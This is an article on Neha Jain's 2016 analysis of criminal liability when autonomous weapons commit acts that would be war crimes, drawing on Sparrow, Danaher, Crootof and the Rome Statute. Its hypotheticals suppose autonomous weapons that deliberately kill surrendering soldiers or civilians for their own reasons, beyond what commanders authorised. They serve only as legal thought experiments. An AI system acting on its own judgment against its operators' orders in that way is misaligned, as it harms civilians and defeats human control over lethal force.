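# Neha Jain on individual criminal responsibility for autonomous weapons

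## Before 2016: the responsibility gap and Jain's work on who counts as a perpetrator

Neha Jain is a scholar of international law who has written mainly on individual guilt for mass atrocities and, more recently, on citizenship and statelessness. In *Autonomous weapons systems*, a chapter in a collection on the law and ethics of such weapons, Jain (2016) asked whom a court could convict when a machine does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it.

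An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Suppose an army sends one to attack armoured vehicles along a road, and the weapon destroys a civilian bus. Nobody ordered an attack on the bus. The officer who launched the weapon did not know the bus was there, and the programmers wrote no instruction to fire on buses. If a gunner had recognised the bus and fired anyway, the gunner could stand trial for a war crime, a serious violation of the laws of war for which the law punishes individuals.

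To convict someone, a prosecutor must establish a mode of liability, the legal basis for tying that person to a crime, such as committing it, ordering it, assisting it or failing to prevent it. The prosecutor must also prove the mental element (*mens rea*), the state of mind that the crime requires. People act with intention when they aim at a result, and with knowledge when they are aware that it will follow. They are reckless when they see a substantial risk and take it anyway, and negligent when they miss a risk that a reasonable person in their position would have seen.

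State responsibility is separate from individual guilt, so a state whose forces break the laws of war can owe reparation without anyone going to prison. McFarland (2020), in *Accountability*, finds that autonomy would leave the law of state responsibility largely as it is, but doubts that this law is enough to restrain violations. That makes individual guilt more important, though the practical questions about it are less settled. According to SIPRI (2022), the Stockholm peace research institute, nobody disputes that humans must stay responsible for these weapons, yet the policy debate has paid little attention to how to hold them responsible.

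### Sparrow's argument

The best-known argument that there may be nobody to blame comes from the philosopher Sparrow (2007). In *Killer Robots*, he imagines an aircraft directed by an artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Sparrow rules out a targeting error or confused orders. In this scenario, the machine has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden.

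Sparrow starts from the premise that just war requires someone who can be held responsible for each death. Otherwise, he argues, we treat our enemies as vermin and fail grieving relatives, who are entitled to know who killed and why. He allows for accidents in which nobody is at fault, but argues that armies should not use a weapon that typically makes it impossible to identify a responsible person.

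Sparrow accepts that programmers could be responsible for the bombing if they were negligent. But careful programmers may have warned the buyer that the system sometimes attacks the wrong target, and they could neither predict nor control the choices of a system that learns from experience. Holding them responsible would be like holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving home. Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. However, orders influence but do not determine what an autonomous machine does, so at some point the officer would be punished for the machine's decision.

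Sparrow also considers whether the machine itself could be held responsible. In Sparrow's view, holding someone responsible means treating them as a fit object of blame and punishment, and punishment requires a capacity to suffer. The machine would have to suffer in a way that would leave us owing it something if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow doubts that machines will ever meet this standard and sees none in development that comes close. Deploying such weapons would therefore either wrong the dead by leaving nobody responsible for their deaths, or wrong the officer by assigning blame for something outside the officer's control. Sparrow concludes that deploying them is unethical, and compares them to child soldiers, who are too independent for a commander to control and too immature to be held responsible for what they do.

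Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, credit the philosopher Andreas Matthias with the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a machine causes a wrong for which no human can fairly be held responsible. They propose that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance for any wrongs the machine might cause. That might meet Sparrow's moral demand, but it would not help a prosecutor much, since a defendant's willingness to take the blame does not supply the missing mental element.

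In criminal law, a client who pays for a killing is guilty along with the hired killer, even though the killer acts autonomously. Sparrow is therefore wrong about criminal law when he assumes, before considering any candidates for responsibility, that where an agent acts autonomously, "it is not possible to hold anyone else responsible for its actions." Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, complains that debates about Sparrow often leave out the legal doctrines for people who direct others to bad ends, and turns to Jain for them.

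Sparrow concedes that if autonomy means only that a weapon is not fully predictable, then using it is like firing long-range artillery. Some shells land off target, and the officer who decided to fire remains responsible. The misidentified bus looks more like a stray shell than like Sparrow's calculating aircraft. Sparrow speaks of moral and legal responsibility together, but an officer can be responsible for a decision to fire without being guilty of a war crime. A court would have to ask separately what the officer intended, knew or foresaw.

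### Jain's route to the question

Jain studied law in Bangalore, went to Oxford as a Rhodes scholar, and in 2007 was a legal intern at the Khmer Rouge trials in Phnom Penh. Jain was a research fellow at the Max Planck Institute for Foreign and International Criminal Law in Freiburg from 2008 to 2010, then spent two years at Georgetown. Jain held posts at the University of Minnesota from 2012 to 2023 and at the European University Institute in Florence from 2019 to 2023. Northwestern Pritzker School of Law's *Neha Jain* now lists Jain as a professor of law and deputy director of the university's Buffett Institute for Global Affairs.

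Jain has written very little about autonomous weapons. Jain's October 2020 CV from the European University Institute lists one work on them, the 2016 chapter, and Jain does not seem to have returned to the subject since. A more recent profile by Northwestern Pritzker School of Law describes research on statelessness and refugee policy, and the school's *Faculty Publications* lists a 2026 book on disability and international law that Jain co-edited.

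Jain brought ideas to the weapons debate from a doctoral thesis, *Theorising the Doctrine of Joint Criminal Enterprise in International Criminal Law* (Jain 2010), and the book that followed in 2014, *Perpetrators and Accessories in International Criminal Law*. Both deal with political and military leaders who are responsible for mass crimes without ever touching a weapon.

Criminal lawyers distinguish the principal, whose crime it is, from the accessory, who contributes to someone else's crime. In *Perpetrators and Accessories in International Criminal Law*, a review of the book, Ohlin (2015) illustrates the difficulty of this distinction using Tony Soprano, a television gangster who sends his man Furio to commit a murder. On the classic common-law view, the principal is whoever performs the prohibited act, so Furio is the murderer and Tony is only an accomplice, which seems backward. American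 law keeps this classification but allows courts to punish accomplices as severely as principals.

Jain thinks it matters who is labelled a perpetrator, even if the sentence is the same, because a conviction censures a person for a particular wrong and should describe it accurately. This is harder in mass atrocities, where the person behind the scenes usually plays a larger part than the person who kills, the reverse of the usual pattern in domestic crime. The leader's crime also differs in kind from the killer's. Genocide consists of many acts by many people, and someone who kills a neighbour for his land may know nothing of the wider plan.

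### Joint criminal enterprise and the control theory

The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia dealt with this through joint criminal enterprise (JCE), which its appeals chamber set out in the *Tadić* case in 1999. The doctrine requires a group of people, a common plan that amounts to or involves a crime, and some participation by the accused. It has three versions, which differ in the state of mind that the prosecution must prove:

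| Version | What the accused must have had in mind |
|---|---|
| JCE I | An intent, shared with the others, to commit the crime |
| JCE II | Knowledge of a system of ill-treatment, and an intent to further it |
| JCE III | An intent to further the group's criminal purpose; the accused then also answers for a foreseeable crime outside the plan, having willingly taken that risk |

Jain finds this too loose a basis for calling someone a principal. Any act that furthers the plan in some way can be enough, which is less than international law requires of an accomplice. It is also unclear how thousands of people, spread across a country and several years, can share an intent. JCE III goes further and makes a person a perpetrator of crimes that the group never agreed on. Jain would keep JCE II and JCE III only as forms of accomplice liability. JCE I can count as principal liability where it amounts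 to co-perpetration, in which each partner's contribution is essential to the crime.

The International Criminal Court (ICC) declined to use JCE and adopted a German theory instead. German courts had long treated the person with the "will of a perpetrator" as the principal, which produced some odd results. One court convicted a woman as a mere accessory after she drowned her sister's newborn, because she had acted in the mother's interest. Another treated a KGB assassin as an aider and the head of the KGB as the principal. The older alternative treats whoever carries out the elements of the offence as the principal, so it doesn't cover a person who commits a crime through somebody else.

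The criminal law theorist Claus Roxin distinguished principals from accessories by their control over the crime. A principal is the central figure in the events and can carry the crime through or block it, while an accessory takes part without that power. On this theory, a person can control a crime by dominating the one who carries it out, and Roxin identified three ways of doing so.

Coercion is the simplest case. If someone kills because of a threat to their own life, German law may excuse them and treat the person who made the threat as the principal.

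Domination can also come from exploiting a mistake. A person who gives the police false information that leads an officer to arrest an innocent man in good faith commits the unlawful arrest through the officer. In the Cat King case, two people persuaded a psychologically dependent man that a demon would massacre a million people unless he sacrificed a particular woman. He stabbed her, and the court convicted all three of attempted murder. The man was the instrument of the other two even though he was guilty himself.

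Roxin added control of an organisation (*Organisationsherrschaft*) in 1963, with Adolf Eichmann and the KGB assassin in mind. Neither coercion nor mistake explained such cases. Nazi records showed, for instance, that nobody had been shot for refusing an order to kill. Roxin argued that the leaders had control because the apparatus worked almost automatically. Anyone who refused could be replaced at once, so a leader could give an order and count on the killing without knowing who would do it. Roxin required a tight hierarchy, interchangeable subordinates and an organisation that operates outside the law. In 1994 Germany's Federal Court of Justice used a variant of the theory to hold members of East Germany's National Defence Council responsible as principals for the shooting of people who tried to flee across the border.

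The border cases are a counterexample to Sparrow's premise. The guards decided for themselves to shoot and were criminally responsible for doing so, and the court held the men behind them responsible too.

### The account that Jain defends

Jain prefers the control theory to its rivals but thinks that Roxin's picture of an organisation comes close to caricature. Mass violence is often spontaneous, and many of the killers belong to no chain of command. Replacements are also limited, because only a few soldiers were there to shoot when a refugee reached the border. It is also awkward to describe subordinates as cogs in a machine and then punish them as free agents.

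Some German scholars would call the leader an instigator instead. Jain replies that an instigator must persuade someone and then leave the decision to them, which does not describe Hitler or Himmler well. Others propose co-perpetration, but that requires a mutual agreement, and the people who carry out mass killings rarely have any say in the plan.

Jain's solution is to look for control at an earlier point, because hardly anyone has the final say over whether an atrocity occurs. The principal is the person who consciously creates, sets in motion or exploits the apparatus that produces it. Jain borrows legal scholar Mark Osiel's image of a village watchmaker who builds a clock, attaches a bomb, winds it up and walks away. The watchmaker is responsible for the explosion even without knowing who will die.

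The apparatus can be a loose network of militias, officials and radio stations rather than a strict hierarchy, provided that the accused holds a position that lets him use it and the individual crimes conform to the prevailing social norm. The result need not be automatic, but it must be more certain than in ordinary instigation. A militia leader who plans an ethnic cleansing and sets up the units to carry it out is a principal, even if he takes no further part. A journalist whose articles urge the killers on is an instigator, because he influences events but has no authority over the apparatus.

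Jain tests this on Germain Katanga and Mathieu Ngudjolo Chui, two militia leaders whom the ICC charged over a 2003 attack on the Congolese village of Bogoro. Prosecutors would no longer have to prove that the militias were rigid organisations of interchangeable soldiers, but they would need more evidence of what the two men did to plan the attack and bring it about.

The mental element has two parts. The accused must have the state of mind that each charged crime requires, including the special intent for genocide, and must also be aware of the circumstances that give them control. It is not entirely clear how firm this awareness must be. Ohlin takes the book to exclude *dolus eventualis*, a civil-law concept close to recklessness, in which a person foresees a possible result and accepts it. But the sentence Ohlin relies on also appears in the thesis, where Jain goes on to say that *dolus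 eventualis* is enough for the second part. The difference would matter for an officer who launches a weapon knowing that it may go wrong.

Jain's theory of perpetration is about people, but parts of it apply fairly well to machines because it deals with harm done through an intermediary. One objection to Roxin was that human beings are not cogs and may develop scruples at the last moment. This objection has much less force when the intermediary is a weapon. It also helps to place the moment of control earlier, when the apparatus is set up, because an officer who launches an autonomous weapon system has no say over its final choice of target.

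Other parts of Jain's account do not apply here. A single strike on a bus can happen without a climate of hatred or a collective plan. More importantly, Jain's principal wants or at least accepts the crime and can be fairly sure that it will happen, whereas the officer who sent the weapon to find tanks did not want the bus destroyed and had no reason to expect it.

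## 2016: the machine as instrument and as subordinate

Jain's chapter grew out of a workshop at the European University Institute in April 2014. It is about twenty pages long and appears in a book that the international lawyer Nehal Bhuta edited with four colleagues. The chapter's subtitle is "new frameworks for individual responsibility", though the two doctrines that Danaher draws from it are old. The chapter is not free to read. The public material consists of Jain's summary, passages that other scholars cite, and Danaher's walkthrough, which does not always separate Jain's reasoning from Danaher's.

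Criminal law usually assumes that an individual person did something and deserves the blame. Jain starts from cases that fit this assumption poorly: those where a group or company acted, where a dangerous animal caused the harm, or where the person who caused it is a child or legally insane. An autonomous weapon raises all of these problems at once. Many people contribute to the attack on the bus, the weapon that fires is not human, and putting it on trial would make little sense, as it would with a young child.

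Jain describes such a weapon as acting partly like a weapon and partly like a combatant. People build, buy and send it to a stretch of road, as they might a missile. But it also picks the target, which is normally the decision for which a soldier is prosecuted. Jain doubts that the machine itself could be guilty. It has "no soul to be damned and no body to be kicked", an old joke about corporations, and it arguably can't act in a way that deserves criminal liability.

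The remaining candidates for responsibility are human, and Jain takes a list of them from Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. They are programmers, the people who build or sell the hardware, military commanders, the subordinates who deploy the weapon and the political leaders who authorise it. Which of them matters most depends on what went wrong. A coding error points to the programmers, while an officer who sends a working weapon to the wrong place has to answer only for the deployment.

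Jain concludes that no single account of responsibility can cover people who do such different jobs. Their actions may instead create "a web of overlapping chains of responsibility", some criminal and some civil. This thesis is cautious, because a manufacturer could owe damages for a defective sensor without anyone being guilty of a war crime. Compensation would not answer Sparrow's complaint that nobody can fairly take the blame for the deaths, so answering it depends largely on the criminal chains.

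### Strong and emergent autonomy

Danaher splits the responsibility gap into two, one between the machine and the harm and the other between the machine and the officer who sent it. Existing doctrines can help with the second, but how much they help depends on what "autonomy" means.

Jain distinguishes two meanings of autonomy. A system has strong autonomy if it can act for reasons "that are internal to it", drawing on its own experience. This is much like human autonomy. A system has emergent autonomy if its behaviour depends on sensor data, which can be unpredictable, and on the probabilistic reasoning by which it learns and corrects its errors. Emergent autonomy requires only the ability to adapt to changing surroundings, not free will or moral judgement.

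Suppose that a strongly autonomous weapon recognises the bus, understands that the passengers are civilians and destroys it anyway, because the wreck will block the enemy's retreat. It is then difficult to hold the officer responsible, because the weapon's decision comes between the officer and the deaths, much as a soldier's would if the soldier had ignored orders.

An emergently autonomous weapon might destroy the same bus because dust and low sun made it look like an armoured carrier. Neither a person nor the machine would have decided to kill civilians. The problem in this case is that the officer could not predict the mistake and may not have been able to check the weapon's identification of the target, since software that learns can be opaque even to its developers.

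The second case is closer to real weapons. Gaeta (2024) points out in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* that some loitering munitions, drones that circle an area until they detect something to attack, already use machine learning to find their targets. These weapons fit the definition of emergent autonomy fairly well, whereas strong autonomy describes Sparrow's imaginary aircraft. A doctrine that works only for strongly autonomous machines would answer Sparrow but would be of little use in prosecuting a real drone strike.

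### Perpetration through another

Danaher illustrates the first doctrine with a poisoning. Grace wants to kill her husband but does not want to give him the poison herself. She mixes it with sugar and asks her ten-year-old son to put some in his father's tea. The boy does, and his father dies.

Nobody would call the boy a murderer. Common-law courts convict Grace as the principal, not just as an accomplice, under the doctrine of innocent agency. The doctrine covers a person who commits a crime by using someone who is not responsible, such as a child or someone acting in ignorance.

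Jain's thesis explains why English lawyers need a special doctrine for this. They normally treat the last free and informed human act before the harm as its cause, so whoever acted earlier can only be an accomplice. The boy's act was not informed, so the law can trace the death back to Grace. German lawyers reach the same result through Roxin's control theory. They call the person behind the act the *Hintermann* and the person in front the *Frontmann*. The *Hintermann* usually exploits some deficit in the *Frontmann*, such as ignorance.

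The intermediary does not have to be weak or entirely blameless. In the English case of *Pagett* (1983), a man fired at police officers while using his girlfriend as a shield, and they shot back and killed her. The court convicted him of manslaughter, reasoning that the officers had fired involuntarily, to save themselves and in the course of their duty. Jain also discusses semi-innocent agency, where the intermediary is guilty of a less serious crime than the one the person behind intends. A commander who secretly wants the bus destroyed might order a soldier to launch a weapon the soldier knows is unreliable. The soldier could be guilty of recklessness and the commander of murder.

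The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that founded the ICC, includes a version of this doctrine. Article 25, which Ambos reproduces in *Individual criminal responsibility*, covers anyone who commits a crime "through another person", whether or not that person is criminally responsible. American law has a narrower rule. *Indirect Perpetration Theory* (2015) quotes the Model Penal Code, a template for state legislation, which applies the doctrine only when the accused causes "an innocent or irresponsible person" to act.

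In the next case, a strongly autonomous weapon takes the boy's place. A commander wants to destroy the bus and gives the weapon false information that the bus is carrying troops. The weapon attacks for its own reasons, but it relies on the false information. If it has a deficit that prevents it from being a responsible agent, it is in much the same position as the boy, and Danaher concludes that the commander can be convicted as the person behind the act.

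The prosecutor would have to prove that the commander intended the weapon to do what it did, or knew that it would. Under the default rule in Article 30 of the Rome Statute, a person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". German law, like Jain's own theory, also requires the person behind the crime to be aware of the circumstances that give them control. This awareness should be easy to prove against a commander who knowingly feeds false data to a machine.

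The comparison with the boy is inexact because he does not know what he is doing, whereas a strongly autonomous weapon might know exactly who is on the bus. It would then resemble an insane adult who understands that a gun kills but cannot be held to account. This difference does not matter under Article 25, where the direct perpetrator's responsibility is irrelevant. It may matter more for the German theory, because a weapon that acts for its own reasons is harder to dominate. A commander can mislead it, but it is unclear what threatening it would mean.

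A defence lawyer could also object that a machine is not "another person", but this would not help a commander who wanted the bus destroyed. If the machine is only a weapon, the commander has committed the crime directly, as someone does with a rifle. Gaeta argues that whoever attacks with an autonomous weapon performs the act of attacking, even when the software selects the target and even when it hits something the user did not intend. Perpetration through another therefore adds little to ordinary criminal law when the killing is deliberate.

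The doctrine is more useful for prosecuting a programmer who secretly instructs the weapon to attack buses. The soldier who launches it is then an innocent human tool, like a police officer who arrests the wrong person on false information, so the question of whether a machine is a person doesn't arise. But the programmer's act could still be hard to classify as a war crime because, as Gaeta notes, a war crime needs a connection to an armed conflict, and programmers usually work in peacetime. A saboteur who writes the code during the war to help one side would be easier to prosecute.

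None of this covers a weapon that goes beyond what the commander authorised. Suppose Grace sends her son with ordinary sugar and the boy adds rat poison from a cupboard on his own initiative. She set events in motion and he is still too young to be responsible, but she has not murdered her husband. The officer who sent the weapon to find armoured vehicles is in the same position.

The officer's intention is missing. Under the Rome Statute, the crime of attacking civilians consists of directing an attack against them, so a prosecutor does not have to prove that anyone died. Gaeta's argument would also make the launch the officer's own act. But the Elements of Crimes, which the ICC uses to interpret the statute, require the accused to have intended civilians to be the object of the attack. The gunman in *Pagett* did not have to want his girlfriend dead, because manslaughter requires less than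 murder, but the Rome Statute has no such lesser version of the crime of attacking civilians.

### Command responsibility

Danaher therefore turns to command responsibility, which makes superiors liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. Because liability rests on this failure, the prosecutor does not have to show that the superior wanted the crime. Spadaro (2023) writes in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* that prosecutors have often used the doctrine as a fallback when they could not prove a leader's direct involvement. It first entered treaty law in the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, and the ICC's version is in Article 28 of the Rome Statute.

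Danaher presents applying the doctrine to strongly autonomous weapons as fairly straightforward. But Spadaro lists two pages of Jain's chapter among proposals to reconfigure the doctrine to accommodate wrongs by machines, which suggests that Jain did not simply assume it would fit.

The prosecutor must first prove that the accused was a superior with effective control over a subordinate. ICC judges define effective control as the material ability to prevent or repress crimes or to refer them to the authorities. Spadaro reproduces a list of signs of such control from the 2016 trial judgment against Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader whom the appeals chamber later acquitted. Some of these signs fit the officer in the bus case, who can send the weapon to a particular place, withdraw it or replace it. Others, such as the power to promote a subordinate or a shared ideology, make no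 sense for a machine.

Even if control over a machine can count toward superior responsibility, which Spadaro disputes, the degree of control depends on the equipment. An officer with a live video link and a working abort command can stop an attack, but one who launches a weapon that flies out of radio range gives up that ability at launch.

Most of Heyns's other candidates drop out at this stage. Neither a software company nor an arms dealer commands the forces that use its products. A defence minister may well have authority over those forces, but Article 28 has a separate and more lenient rule for superiors who do not act as military commanders, which applies only if the crimes concerned activities within the superior's "effective responsibility and control".

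The next element is knowledge or a substitute for it. A military commander must have known that the forces were committing or about to commit crimes, or should have known in the circumstances. Other superiors must have known this or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" it. This element is easy to apply to an officer who watches the video feed, sees schoolchildren through the windows of the bus and lets the attack continue. It is much harder to apply to an officer without a feed, because a general awareness that machines make mistakes differs from knowing that this one is about to hit a bus.

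The kind of autonomy also affects how much warning a commander gets. Danaher observes that command responsibility assumes behaviour rational and predictable enough for a commander to anticipate. A strongly autonomous weapon might give some warning, like a soldier who talks about killing prisoners. If it treated civilian vehicles as acceptable targets on earlier missions, the officer has reason to worry about the next mission. A weapon that misreads a bus in unusual light may have performed perfectly until then, giving the officer no warning.

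The superior must also have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within their power. In *Bemba*, the trial judges identified separate duties to prevent crimes, to repress them and to submit them to the competent authorities, and held that a superior can be liable for failing in any of these. A commander who learns of a massacre the next morning can therefore still be responsible for failing to act against the killers.

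Of these duties, only prevention applies easily to a machine. The officer can abort the attack or keep the weapon away from roads that civilians use. After a strike, the officer can report it and ground the weapon, but cannot discipline the weapon or hand it over for trial. An investigation might find that a technician was careless, but the case would then concern a human subordinate and whatever crime the technician had committed.

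Article 28 also requires causation, since it covers crimes that subordinates commit "as a result of" the superior's failure to exercise control properly. If the officer had ten seconds to abort and did nothing, the connection is clear. If the weapon fired half a second after detecting the bus, nobody could have intervened, and the prosecutor would have to look for an earlier failure, perhaps that the officer didn't limit the search to a stretch of road closed to civilian traffic. That limit would have saved the passengers, which helps prove causation, but knowledge would be harder to prove because the officer may have had no sign of an impending crime at that point.

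Finally, the superior must have control when the subordinate commits the crime. An officer who takes over the unit the next morning is not responsible for the bus. For human soldiers, this usually depends on who was in command that day, but control over a weapon may be greatest before launch and gone by the time it fires. A prosecutor could argue that the limits an officer sets in advance are a form of control that continues throughout the flight, just as Jain's watchmaker remains responsible for a bomb he has walked away from.

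## 2016: what the commander must have known or foreseen

Jain calls the conduct of an AWS "inherently unpredictable and dangerous", so an officer who launches one knows that it may misidentify a vehicle, but not when this will happen or whose vehicle it will be. A prosecutor can usually find out who launched the weapon and where they sent it, but it is much harder to say whether the officer's general awareness of this risk amounts to a guilty state of mind.

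### Four thresholds

The answer depends on which rule the prosecutor uses. Articles 28 and 30 of the Rome Statute, which the University of Minnesota's *General Principles of Criminal Law* reproduces, and the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions set four different thresholds:

| Rule | Whom it covers | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Rome Statute, Article 30 | Anyone, unless another rule provides otherwise | Meant to cause the result, or was aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events" |
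| Rome Statute, Article 28 | Military commanders | Knew of the crimes, or "should have known" in the circumstances |
| Rome Statute, Article 28 | Other superiors | Knew, or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crimes |
| 1977 protocol, Article 85 | Anyone whose unlawful attack kills or injures civilians | Acted "wilfully", which can include recklessness |

Under Article 30, a person who doesn't aim to cause a consequence must be aware that it "will" occur. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explain that this covers someone who is virtually certain that an attack will hit civilians. It doesn't cover an officer who thinks a mistake is merely possible. The ICC kept to this strict reading in the *Katanga* case and, according to Zamani's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*,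 declined to extend liability to people who foresee a risk and accept it. Lawyers still disagree about whether such acceptance of risk, known as *dolus eventualis*, could meet the separate requirement to attack civilians "intentionally".

Article 85 deals with grave breaches, violations that the Geneva Conventions and the protocol treat as especially serious. The Red Cross commentary on the protocol interprets "wilfully" to cover a person who isn't certain of a result but accepts that it may happen, though not ordinary negligence. International tribunals have largely agreed, so an officer who foresaw the danger to civilians and attacked anyway could be guilty of a grave breach but not guilty under the Rome Statute. But Cox (2021), in *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes*, disputes that the tribunals' judgments make recklessness enough for war crimes in general.

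Of the two doctrines in Jain's chapter, perpetration through another has the higher threshold. Danaher points out that a court would have to lower it to apply the doctrine to someone who launched an unpredictable weapon. Command responsibility already has lower thresholds, which Danaher equates with negligence for military commanders and recklessness for civilian superiors.

### What counts as reckless

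Danaher, who is probably following Jain's chapter here, reports two disagreements about what it means to see a substantial risk and take it anyway.

One disagreement is over whether the accused or the court decides that a risk is substantial. On the stricter view, the accused must have recognised the risk as substantial. On the other, the accused need only have recognised some risk, and the court decides how serious it was. Danaher observes that a risk civilians find alarming may be routine to a military commander. The stricter view therefore has the awkward result that officers become harder to convict as they grow more used to civilian deaths. The other view avoids this, but it may allow a court to punish someone for misjudging a risk by a standard that nobody in their profession applies.

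Bo and colleagues define recklessness as deliberately taking an unjustifiable risk, so it depends on the reason for taking the risk as well as the risk's size. An officer might be justified in accepting a fairly high chance of error to stop an armoured column from overrunning a town, but not to destroy one parked truck.

The other disagreement is about what the accused must have foreseen. Nearly every commander foresees a general risk of collateral damage, if that is enough. Hardly anyone who launches an autonomous weapon can foresee harm to a particular group of people, because the weapon chooses the target later. A court could require foresight of a risk more specific than the first but less specific than the second, such as a risk to civilian vehicles on that road at dusk. An officer who had read a test report about the sensor's poor performance in low sun could then be held responsible,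 even without knowing that a bus was on its way.

### One error rate, two risks

The risk can look small or large depending on whether a court describes it per attack or over a whole campaign. As an invented example, suppose that each time the weapon attacks, there is a 0.5% chance that it has mistaken a civilian vehicle for an armoured one, and that the errors are independent. Over a campaign of 400 attacks, the expected number of errors is 400 × 0.005 = 2, and the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.995^400, or about 87%.

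An officer who launches a single attack therefore takes a 0.5% risk, while the general who orders the campaign takes an 87% risk with the same weapon.

Under Article 30, the officer is far from knowing that civilians will be hit. The general has good reason to expect it, though 87% is still short of virtual certainty. If the campaign grows to 1,000 attacks, the figure passes 99%. A prosecutor could turn almost any small risk into near certainty by counting enough attacks, and this is as true of artillery as of autonomous weapons. Even near certainty would not prove the crime of attacking civilians, because the general expects mistakes but does not intend civilians to be the target.

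It is a separate war crime to launch an attack knowing that the incidental civilian harm will be "clearly excessive" compared with the overall military advantage. Looking at the whole campaign helps the prosecutor prove knowledge, but it also means weighing the harm against the whole campaign's military advantage. Harm to two civilian vehicles would probably not be clearly excessive when weighed against 398 armoured ones.

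Recklessness is more sensitive to the choice. Lawyers could dispute whether a 0.5% risk of killing a bus full of passengers is substantial. An 87% risk clearly is, so the general would have to argue that the campaign justified it. But if the law requires foresight of the particular harm, both go free, because neither foresaw the harm to this bus.

A defence minister who has read the test results has information which clearly indicates that some attacks will go wrong. But Article 28 concerns crimes that subordinates are committing or about to commit, and an error rate does not show when or where an error will happen. It indicates that the weapon will probably be right in any one attack. A similar problem arises under the "should have known" standard for military commanders, because a reasonable commander would expect about two errors in the campaign but would predict that any given attack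 would be free of error. Either superior could also object that a machine's mistake is not a subordinate's crime.

It seems fairest to measure the risk over whatever the accused decided. The officer would then answer for one launch and the general for the campaign. But an army could exploit this by dividing the campaign among 400 officers, none of whom takes a risk above 0.5%. The people most certain that civilians will die are also the furthest from any particular strike. An official who buys the weapon for thousands of attacks can be practically sure of it. Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, describes the military lawyer Geoffrey Corn's proposal for "procurement responsibility", which would make such officials answer for foreseeable failures in weapons review.

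Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since copies of a weapon may run the same software and face the same dust and low sun. If errors cluster, the average may still be two per campaign, but many campaigns will have none and a few will have a dozen. After the first destroyed bus, a commander should then expect a higher risk of error in the next attack, which would not follow if errors were independent and their rate already known.

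Crootof raises a related problem with the Yugoslavia tribunal's test for command responsibility, which required information "sufficiently alarming to justify further inquiry". It is unclear whether one robot's unlawful act would put a commander on notice about that robot alone or about every robot with the same programming. If shared software caused the act, the commander has reason to worry about all of them. Crootof does not think unpredictability alone should count as notice, because commanders would then always be on notice that human soldiers might commit crimes too.

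### The reasonable commander

Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) uses a case much like that of the bus to contrast two operators. One is at most negligent, because they fail to stop the attack only because the danger to civilians never occurs to them. The other foresees the danger and lets the attack continue.

To decide whether the first operator was negligent, a court would ask what a reasonable professional would have foreseen. Danaher doubts that the answer is clear when the machine does something unprecedented. A court can compare a gunner with generations of other gunners, but nobody has much experience of a new weapon that adapts to its surroundings. Danaher thinks that a reasonable commander must always foresee *some* risk, because the weapons are lethal and military operations are dangerous. If that were enough, launching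 the weapon would itself be negligent, and the standard would no longer separate careful officers from careless ones.

Testing can supply some of the missing experience. States party to the 1977 protocol must review the legality of new weapons, and Bo and colleagues suggest that these reviews can inform manuals on when a weapon is safe to use. They say that disregarding the manual could be negligent. An officer who sends the weapon out at dusk against the manual's advice has a weak defence. If the manual doesn't cover dusk because nobody tested the weapon then, the people who approved the weapon are more at fault.

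International law mostly leaves negligence to other bodies of law, apart from command responsibility. Crootof notes, however, that Azerbaijan and the Netherlands allow prosecutions for war crimes committed negligently. In 1921 a German court convicted a captain of causing death through culpable negligence after he passed on what he wrongly took to be an order to kill enemy wounded. A modern court would probably treat that as intentional killing. Vuletić's *Accountability in Autonomous Combat* (2025) proposes a new crime of negligently deploying an autonomous weapon.

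### Would a low threshold deter useful weapons?

Danaher worries that if it is too easy to convict commanders, armies may stop using autonomous weapons and companies may stop developing them. Campaigners for a ban would welcome this, but others would object that society would lose the benefits of the technology, as they might with self-driving cars.

How serious this is depends on what armies would do instead. Suppose human crews would hit eight civilian vehicles in the same 400 attacks (again an invented figure), compared with the weapon's two. An officer who risks prison for the weapon's errors but not for the crews' has a reason to send the crews, who would hit six more civilian vehicles. If the crews would hit only one, the deterrent would save lives. The argument therefore supports treating equally dangerous methods alike more than it supports a high threshold for autonomous weapons.

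Danaher gives no evidence of how strong the deterrent would be, and military law gives some reason to doubt it would be overwhelming. American military law already criminalizes some negligent killings. Crootof cites a 1979 decision in which a military court saw a "special need" for this in the armed forces because careless acts there are so dangerous. But soldiers generally have immunity for violence that complies with the laws of war, so the threat of prosecution is weaker in combat than in a training accident.

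### Crootof's war torts

Crootof would not lower the threshold. *War Torts* sets aside what Crootof calls the easy cases, such as a programmer who tells a weapon to commit a war crime, or an officer who recklessly deploys one in a city when it cannot tell civilians from soldiers. The hard case is an accident that nobody intended or recklessly caused. Crootof thinks such accidents are inevitable because complex systems eventually fail in ways their designers did not expect. In Crootof's view, nobody should be convicted when they happen.

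Crootof objects to punishing negligence mainly because criminal law exists to prohibit conduct, while the law tolerates some unintended civilian deaths in war. If negligence were enough, "every commander would be a war criminal". Prosecutors would have to choose among a huge number of possible defendants, and their choices would look political. The rule would also be hard to confine to autonomous weapons, since a careless artillery strike can kill as many people. Crootof agrees with Sparrow that punishing someone for a machine's unpredictable acts would be unjust, but doesn't conclude that using the machine is wrong.

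Crootof argues that the state should pay instead. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim compensation, and Crootof proposes the name "war torts" for serious violations of the laws of war that give rise to state responsibility. For autonomous weapons, liability would be strict. Victims would not have to prove that anyone was careless or trace an error through complicated software, and states can afford to compensate them. Strict liability also gives a state a reason to consider how often it uses the weapon, as well as how carefully.

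In the example of 400 attacks, this removes the need to choose a unit of risk. The state expects to pay for two vehicles whether someone counts the attacks one at a time or together, and doubling the number of attacks doubles the expected bill.

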